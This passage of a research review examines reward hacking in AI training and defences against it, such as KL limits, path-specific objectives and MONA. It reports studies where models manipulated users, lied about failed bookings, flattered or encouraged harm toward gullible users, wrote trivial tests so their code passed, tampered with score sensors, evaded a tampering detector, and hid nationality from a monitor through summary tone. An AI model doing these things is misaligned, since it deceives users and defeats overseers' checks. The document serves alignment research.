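As long as the true model of the demonstrators is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrators, and no finite limit allows an action they would never take. This keeps errors in the imitation from loosening the limit, but it does nothing about bad habits the demonstrators really have.

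The system's requests for help are a drawback, but they must become rarer in the long run. Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic models, so it remains untested. Training several models and taking the lowest probability among them would be a rough approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

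### Tests of selection at decision time

Best-of-n has had much more testing. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In the typical case of reward hacking, it rises to a peak and then falls, so a developer only has to find the peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using a sample of answers for which both the proxy and the true reward are available.

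It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, giving more weight to higher scores. One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a proxy made misleading for only the top 5%. From about n = 50, a well-tuned soft rule achieved around 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer. When the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it and use the base model.

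The main limitation is that the developer needs some true rewards to tune with. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger and more expensive scorer, but that scorer is also a proxy. The support company would have to find out which of its sampled replies helped users, and it chose conversation length as its proxy to avoid doing that.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoids this by lowering the scores of unusual answers. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so they subtract its prediction error from each answer's score and pick the answer with the highest result. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of problems. They had trained the predictor only on the first set, which was grade-school mathematics. The table gives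 the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

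The penalty prevented most of the decline on grade-school maths and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. But picking the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, beat the reward model on all three sets and beat the combination on the two harder ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from ignoring a bad scorer. Some may also have come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. The penalty might also demote a correct answer in an unusual style for the same reason.

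*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot-control study mentioned earlier, measured safety as well as success. A robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator scored each for progress and safety. The researchers ran 60 simulated tasks, such as handing over a can without touching the person's hand. They then introduced errors into the scoring simulator.

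With an accurate scorer, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% of runs and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the flawed scorers, safe completion rose to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. Selection still helped slightly on average, but it did harm in some groups of tasks. In one group involving people, going from 30 candidates to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so they are illustrations and not typical cases.

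Filtering out every movement that the scorer predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. When the researchers applied such a filter to saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may come from the counting method, which left out 268 decisions where the filter rejected all five candidates. But the problem remains, because the filter relies on the scorer's predictions and so can't catch unsafe movements that the scorer wrongly predicts to be safe.

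Soft selection helped modestly when the simulated arm responded too weakly, raising safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cutting violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. It made less difference when the errors were in the predicted positions of objects. Refitting the balance between safety and progress was unreliable. It made both measures worse for the weakly responding arm, and for the position errors it set the weight on safety to zero.

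### Which defences carry over to prompts and weights

A developer who limits n in best-of-n sampling may still be optimising the same flawed proxy through training or prompt-writing. Wahi's comparison of these routes contains no new experiments on language models, but it includes a calculated example with five possible outputs, in which the base model's average true reward is 0.31. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces. Limiting n works well for this proxy, because best-of-n first raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows into the thousands.

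A second proxy overrates a worthless output that the base model already produces half the time, so selection makes things worse from the start. Producing that output every time is a departure of only 0.69 nats from the base model, which even a tight limit allows. A small, restricted adjustment meant to represent prompt changes also failed, ending with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. Limits on departure therefore protect against rare mistakes in the proxy, but common ones have to be fixed in the proxy itself.

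Several defences work in a similar way for weights, selection and prompts. A developer can block access to stored answers and keep some test cases hidden from whatever is being optimised. They can also plant a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so that a system that "passes" it has probably seen the answer key. Combining several scorers can also help, but only if they don't share a blind spot, such as a preference for long answers.

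The KL limit carries over less well. The penalty enforces it in training and the cap on n enforces it in selection, but limiting how much of a prompt may change is not equivalent, because one added line can transform a model's behaviour. Combining methods also weakens the guarantee. If the support company rewrites its chatbot's prompt and then uses best-of-10, the 1.4-nat limit applies only relative to the chatbot with the new prompt. If the new prompt makes the manipulative reply 50 times as common, raising its rate to 5%, best-of-10 will send it about 40% of the time.

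## Keeping influence over users out of the objective

A limit on KL divergence does not distinguish between a reply that earns a high rating by helping the user and one that earns it by manipulating them. Another group of designs lets the system optimise as hard as it can, but stops it from gaining reward by changing people. To build one, a designer has to know which of the system's effects on people feed back into its reward.

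### Two ways to get a click

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work this out with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows the system's decision, its reward and the relevant variables in between, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A simplified version looks like this:

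- articles shown → clicks
- articles shown → the user's later opinions → clicks
- the user's original opinions → the user's later opinions

The designers want the system to get clicks only by finding articles that suit the user, but the reward is the same if it gets them by changing the user to suit the articles.

Suppose a feed shows ten articles per session. The user clicks on 50% of gardening articles and, at first, 30% of angry political ones. Seeing one angry article works them up, and they then click on 80% of the angry articles that follow. Ten gardening articles earn 5 clicks on average, while ten angry ones earn 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. A system that maximises clicks will fill the feed with angry articles, although the user initially preferred gardening.

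A system has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable could raise its objective. To test for one, Everitt and colleagues keep the system's best decision fixed but give the variable the value it would have had after a different decision. If the expected reward changes, the incentive exists. Here the best decision is to show ten angry articles. If the user saw them but had the opinions they would have had after reading about gardening, the articles would earn 3 clicks instead of 7.5, so the system has a control incentive over the user's opinions.

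Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. When there is a chain, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. If the worked-up user had clicked on only 45% of angry articles, ten of them would have earned about 4.4 clicks. The system would have shown gardening articles instead and, provided politics didn't affect the user's interest in gardening, would have gained nothing from changing their opinions.

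The diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is or whether a real learning algorithm would learn to act on it, and they are only as good as the designer's knowledge of what causes what. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a simulation in which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did learn to act on such an incentive. It used its early recommendations to polarise simulated users, so that later recommendations catering to the polarised views would succeed more reliably.

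### Predicting what the original user would click

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the reward. The company trains a separate model of the user's preferences and rewards the system for the clicks that this model predicts, instead of the clicks that occur. The diagram becomes:

- articles shown → predicted clicks
- the user's original opinions → predicted clicks
- articles shown → the user's later opinions

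The articles may still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. In the example, ten gardening articles now score 5 and ten angry ones score 3, so the system chooses the gardening articles. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for articles the user would like.

This works only if the predictions describe the original user. Suppose the company trains its predictor on complete sessions from the old feed. Users in those sessions clicked on 75% of the angry articles, because they saw most of them after the first had made them angry. The predictor learns that figure, so ten angry articles score 7.5 again, and the score again includes the feed's influence on users. Everitt and colleagues propose training the predictor on how many clicks each article would get if the user saw it by itself.

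*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether the redesign is as safe as it looks in its diagram. Under one plausible reading, the system would recommend different things if recommendations affected people differently, so it might still be influencing users in a goal-directed way. Training on contaminated click data is one way this could happen. The diagram covers a single session and omits the process that built the predictor, which can restore the link missing from the diagram.

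### Path-specific objectives

Predicted clicks ignore all later effects, including some that a company may legitimately want to count. For example, it might want credit when a user comes back because the recommendations were good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea so that a designer can exclude some effects and keep others. (The same kind of diagram can describe short-horizon training such as MONA, which excludes effects that pass through later steps.)

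"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to write a reward that specifies which beliefs users ought to have. Market prices can be delicate for a different reason, since deliberately influencing them may be illegal.

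The objective works as follows:

1. The designer draws the diagram and marks the delicate variables.
2. The designer chooses a default action, such as showing what a simple, trusted feed would show.
3. A simulation estimates how the delicate variables would develop under the default.
4. The system scores each possible action as if the delicate variables had developed in that way, while everything else responds to the action normally.

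In symbols, if a is an action, ā the default and Z the delicate variables, the system maximises

expected reward(a, Z(ā)),

where Z(ā) means the values that Z would take under the default. Since Z(ā) doesn't depend on a, the system can't raise its score by changing Z.

The choice of default strongly affects what the system shows. If the default is ten gardening articles, the simulated user stays calm, and gardening articles score 5 while angry ones score 3. If the company uses its existing angry feed as the default, the simulated user gets angry whatever the system does. Ten angry articles then score 7.5, so the system shows them. It has no incentive to change users' opinions, but it chooses articles as though those opinions will change anyway, and showing those articles changes them.

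When a full simulation isn't possible, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how the delicate variable normally develops, or holding the variable at its current value. They demonstrate the second option in a small puzzle where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points, but an agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path.

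If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. Designers often want this behaviour. A news feed, for example, should respond when an election makes people more interested in politics. But the agent also takes the short path after pushing the person in by accident. A feed built this way could change its users slightly by accident, adapt to the changed users, and then change them further.

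Farquhar and colleagues saw roughly this kind of drift in a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users came back more often when they got good recommendations, and they became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated the first effect as a fair goal and the second as delicate. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, so selection favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable.

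Scoring the recommenders with a path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

### Choosing and modelling the forbidden path

Removing an incentive makes an AI system safe only if its unintended influence is mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions. In their counterexample, the articles a person finds most interesting happen to be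 the ones that would radicalise them. A feed with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show those articles.

The modelling is also hard. To score ten angry articles correctly, the company needs to know how many clicks they would get from a user with a gardening reader's opinions. Nobody can observe this over a whole session, because reading the articles changes the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify these effects, so the company has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. It also has to measure opinions, which are harder to observe than clicks.

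Somebody must also decide which effects are off limits. In the simulated feed, the researchers allowed the system to build loyalty, but a critic of social media might call the same variable compulsive use. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision, and their mathematics doesn't help anyone make it.

For a chatbot, the decision is harder still, because changing what users believe is much of its job. A customer who asks the support chatbot about a strange charge wants to learn what it is. If the company excluded every effect that passes through the user's beliefs, the chatbot would get no reward for a clear and correct explanation. Replies that inform and replies that manipulate both affect the rating through the user's beliefs. To separate them, the designer would have to split "beliefs" into finer variables, such as true beliefs about the bill and false fears about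 the account, and then measure each one. That is close to specifying good outcomes, which the method was supposed to avoid. Path-specific objectives are a better fit for recommending articles or films, where a company can treat the user's tastes as something it shouldn't try to influence.

### Training on users' approval

Without any such limit, training on users' reactions can make a model behave harmfully. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, collected ratings and trained on the conversations rated especially good or bad. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, although the researchers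 had deliberately chosen settings where it could earn good ratings.

The table describes what the model learned and adds an assessment of whether a path-specific objective would have helped. The assessment assumes that the designer marks the user's beliefs, wishes and choices as delicate.

| Setting | What the model learned | Would a path-specific objective remove the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | No. The user already wanted encouragement |
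| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | No. The user already held the views |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks, because users who went ahead gave later replies better ratings | Yes, because the gain comes from changing the user's choice |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | To say that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip | Yes, if the designer can model what the user would have believed after an honest reply |

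In the therapy and politics settings, the model exploited tendencies users already had. A reward based on users' original opinions would still favour flattery there, because those users liked being flattered from the start. Keeping influence out of the objective therefore addresses the steering of users, but preventing sycophancy in general also requires a better measure of what is good for them.

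Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without being told that these users were gullible, because its objective was to maximise ratings and treating each kind of user differently earns the highest total.

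The researchers first tried to fix the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but they improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. A developer who checked only those scores would have concluded that the fix had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried four versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter had more trouble recognising. In the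 therapy and politics settings, the filter was good at spotting harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

Ordinary tests missed much of this. Training often made no difference to the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and it made none at all when only 2% of users were exploitable. Asking the model to reason privately before answering didn't help either. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

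Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour. But no real person took part, and Williams and colleagues say the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. The study is good evidence that models trained this way will find and exploit people who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show how many such people there are. The researchers also expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but they saw no significant increase in conversations of up to ten turns, which they attributed to unstable training.

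Later work on data curation has not solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results from carefully written advice than the standard safety data achieved here, but they didn't expect the effect to withstand training that rewards cheating. Balcells Obeso and colleagues got harmful examples past a filter.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months after Williams and colleagues posted their study, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

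The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the ratings, so the episode is much more realistic than the simulations but weaker evidence about cause.

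OpenAI's checks did not catch the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to launch measured it. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were partly the same kind of signal that had helped make the model sycophantic. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

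One of the planned remedies again raises the question of which effects should count. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Chang similarly argues that engagement objectives fail because they count consequences over too short a period and for too few people. Counting longer-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But it also gives the system credit for more of what happens after a reply, including any lasting change in what the user wants, so a chatbot that made people dependent on it could score very well.

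### Experiments on live feeds

The incentive in the feed example exists only if the articles change people's opinions and the changed opinions produce more clicks. Field experiments have tested the first condition much more directly than the second.

In the 2020 US election studies, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first, which removes predicted engagement from the ranking. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual feed. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

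*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that a chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Users also moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. One expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concluded that a chronological feed isn't a reasonable alternative, because people like its content less and more of it is untrustworthy. A company that stops ranking for engagement loses some useful filtering.

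A companion study removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that 193,880 users consented. Those whose feeds were unchanged spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, while those who saw no reshares spent 64% more. The share of news from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, but polarisation again did not change significantly.

These results could mean that feeds hardly affect political attitudes, or that removing the algorithm doesn't undo what it has already done. A later experiment on X supports the second explanation. In 2023, researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made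 users' political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

The changes were modest. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a summary of the same experiment, reports that users who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. This shift could be a side effect of showing people engaging posts, so it doesn't show that X's algorithm gained clicks by changing opinions. But it makes the predicted-clicks design harder to carry out, because a company whose feed has run for years may no longer have data on its users' original opinions.

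In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a more selective change, also on X. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension reordered participants' feeds as they loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as polarising if it expressed at least four of them.

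The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. For the remaining week, one group saw polarising posts much further down their feeds, and another saw extra ones at random positions. Each had a control group with an unaltered feed. The table shows the main differences from the control groups. Warmth is a rating of how participants felt towards supporters of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

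| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Time spent on X | No significant change | No significant change |

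Stanford (2025), where several of the researchers work, compares the two-point improvement to about three years of change in the general US population, which makes a small effect sound large. Both confidence intervals for warmth nearly reach zero, and the effects on anger didn't last until the survey after the experiment. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This is good evidence that what a feed shows can change how people feel about their opponents.

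There is much weaker evidence that such changes increase engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts got no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effect on reposts, likes or daily visits. X would apparently have lost little engagement over one week by showing fewer of these polarising posts. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* similarly reports that changing ranking algorithms for six months reduced polarisation without necessarily reducing engagement. The organisers call the effects of such a change permanent, but a six-month experiment can't establish that.

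None of these experiments used a path-specific objective. Piccardi and colleagues penalised a type of post regardless of how it affected users. This is much easier to build because the system has to analyse posts but not model users' opinions. It also covers side effects, which a path-specific objective does not. However, someone has to identify the content to penalise in advance, and an algorithm that still maximises engagement can promote other kinds of harmful content.

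### What the law requires

Current law mostly regulates the risks and presentation of these systems, and only indirectly what they optimise. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including their recommendation algorithms, and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The EU's AI Act, which also covers chatbots, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

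Regulators and courts have begun to act on platforms' design choices. In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok for addictive design. *Why we turn to AI systems*, from the European think tank CFG, calls this the first time a regulator applied the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties to mental health. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms. CFG describes the verdict as the first of its kind and notes that appeals were pending.

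A platform can comply with the rule on profiling and still maximise watch time in its default feed. CFG argues that regulators should ask whether a design feature acts on a known risk pathway, instead of having to prove that a platform caused someone's illness. A reward that increases when users change would be a natural feature to examine, because a regulator could find it in the company's training objective before anyone was harmed.

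## Rewarding each step without its later outcomes

The designer of a path-specific objective has to name in advance the effects that shouldn't count. Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent multi-step reward hacks. It gives an action no credit for what happens at later steps, so nobody has to know which later effects would be harmful.

Suppose the support company trains its chatbot on the star rating that users give at the end of a conversation. In its third message, the chatbot can answer the user's question or hint at a problem with the account. If it hints at a problem, it can say a few messages later that it has fixed it, and the relieved user gives five stars instead of the usual three. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the third message with the later rating, so it reinforces the hint. Under MONA, an overseer judges the third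 message without waiting for the rating. If there is no sign of an account problem, the overseer will probably score the hint below a plain answer, even without working out what the hint was for.

### The objective and the theorem

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest average value of

r(s, a) + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …,

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards one and two steps later, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

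r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

In the chatbot example, the third message earns no immediate reward. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the hint with 5 and the plain answer with 3. MONA might instead credit the hint with 0.2 and the answer with 0.7. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the two objectives with causal influence diagrams. They prove that, when choosing its action at step i of a task with T steps,

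- an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the states and rewards at every step from i to T;
- a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state, immediate reward and approval at step i, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof traces the arrows in each diagram. An action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end. In ordinary training, the rewards all along this chain count towards the action, but under MONA they don't, so the agent gains nothing by influencing a later state.

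Two further results apply when the overseer's approval of an action equals the reward that some expert would go on to earn after it. A perfectly trained MONA agent then earns at least as much reward as the expert, and it is optimal if the expert is. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but how much better depends on the overseer's foresight.

A designer can also compromise by counting rewards over a limited number of steps. Looking further ahead usually makes the agent more capable and hacking more likely, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second and ends with −91.

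### Decoupled approval

The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the approval for its current step. It could do this by misleading the overseer or by interfering with whatever records the score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a defence against some kinds of interference. It builds on the idea of approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano described in 2014, and works as follows:

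1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other.
3. Training uses the supervisor's score to update only the action that the agent asked about.

For example, suppose working deserves an approval of 1, and pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next recorded score. If the agent gets a score for the action it carries out, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so it learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button 20% of the time, this adds an average of 2 to the score, whichever action it asks about. Asking about working then scores 3 on average and asking about pressing the button scores 2, so training favours working.

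Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average update if it adds the same amount to every possible score. The proof doesn't cover tampering that favours some actions over others, such as when a chatbot persuades its supervisor that manipulation is good service.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's score, and the agent can move the blocks. The table shows the results for one task.

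| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a score the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring later rewards. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to apples, but they didn't set up opportunities to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in a way that often went undetected. The approval in these tests came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with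 fallible human supervisors.

### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In those two, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the first step also received credit for the second step's reward.

In the coding task, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The score for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. This imitates a situation where developers can't check the work themselves and have to rely partly on the agent's own checks. The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini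 was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking heavily. When a problem asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent often wrote code that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

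Easy tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why training with MONA didn't produce them. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, put this objection to Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Lindner thought the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, and that Gemini didn't tend to write trivial ones in the first place. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, but the scoring model's ratings and Gemini's existing tendencies probably helped to produce the good ones.

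### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second task, the model reads a synthetic application for a $5,000 loan and summarises it. It then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. They first marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. Finally, they made every applicant now marked "accept" Welsh and the rest English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

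The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, one applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary presented her finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when the researchers changed only her nationality to English.

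The MONA agents scored about 0.4. To check what the decisions depended on, the researchers swapped the nationality on applications and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the ordinary agents were using nationality.

Training on the final decision can produce hidden signals even when nothing penalises open ones. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality.

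MONA gives the agent no credit for putting useful information in the summary. The experiment made this easier to overcome because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the agent could repeat everything relevant. Lindner expected worse performance with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also scored the summaries for completeness. A summary might also reveal nationality by accident. Lindner told Filan that a MONA agent might then learn to use the clue in its decision, because that takes only one step, and that this could still happen with stronger training.

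### Blocking the camera

The third setting is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The task ends after 50 moves or when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box, then pushing both boxes into the hole to earn 2 points.

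Here the researchers trained an expert that pushes in only one box, and based a separate approval score on how much reward this expert would go on to earn. Blocking the camera doesn't help an expert that never uses a second box, so blocking it gains no approval, even if the overseer doesn't know the trick exists.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did what the designer wanted. As the researchers let it look further ahead, it began to block the camera, first from positions where this took the fewest moves. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it could still succeed without blocking the camera when it looked something like five to fifteen steps ahead, according to Lindner.

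Another test started with an agent that always cheated. MONA trained it to stop, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick. However, random errors in the overseer's ratings are an easy test. The experiment didn't include an overseer who consistently overrates a step that happens to set up a hack, which would be more dangerous.

### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's benefits depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a further version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the resulting score as approval. Because the frozen copy made the decisions, the agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its own future decisions.

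Hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants, and the frozen model rejected gloomy applications without being trained to. Changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the decision. Approval now depended on the summary's actual result, so any summary that led to a high score was approved, whatever the reason.

The same thing had probably happened early in ordinary training. At first, a frozen model given the ordinary agents' summaries scored nearly as well as the agents themselves. Later the agents became much better than the frozen model at reading their own summaries, which suggests that they had developed a code for passing information between the two steps.

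Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which the table lists from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
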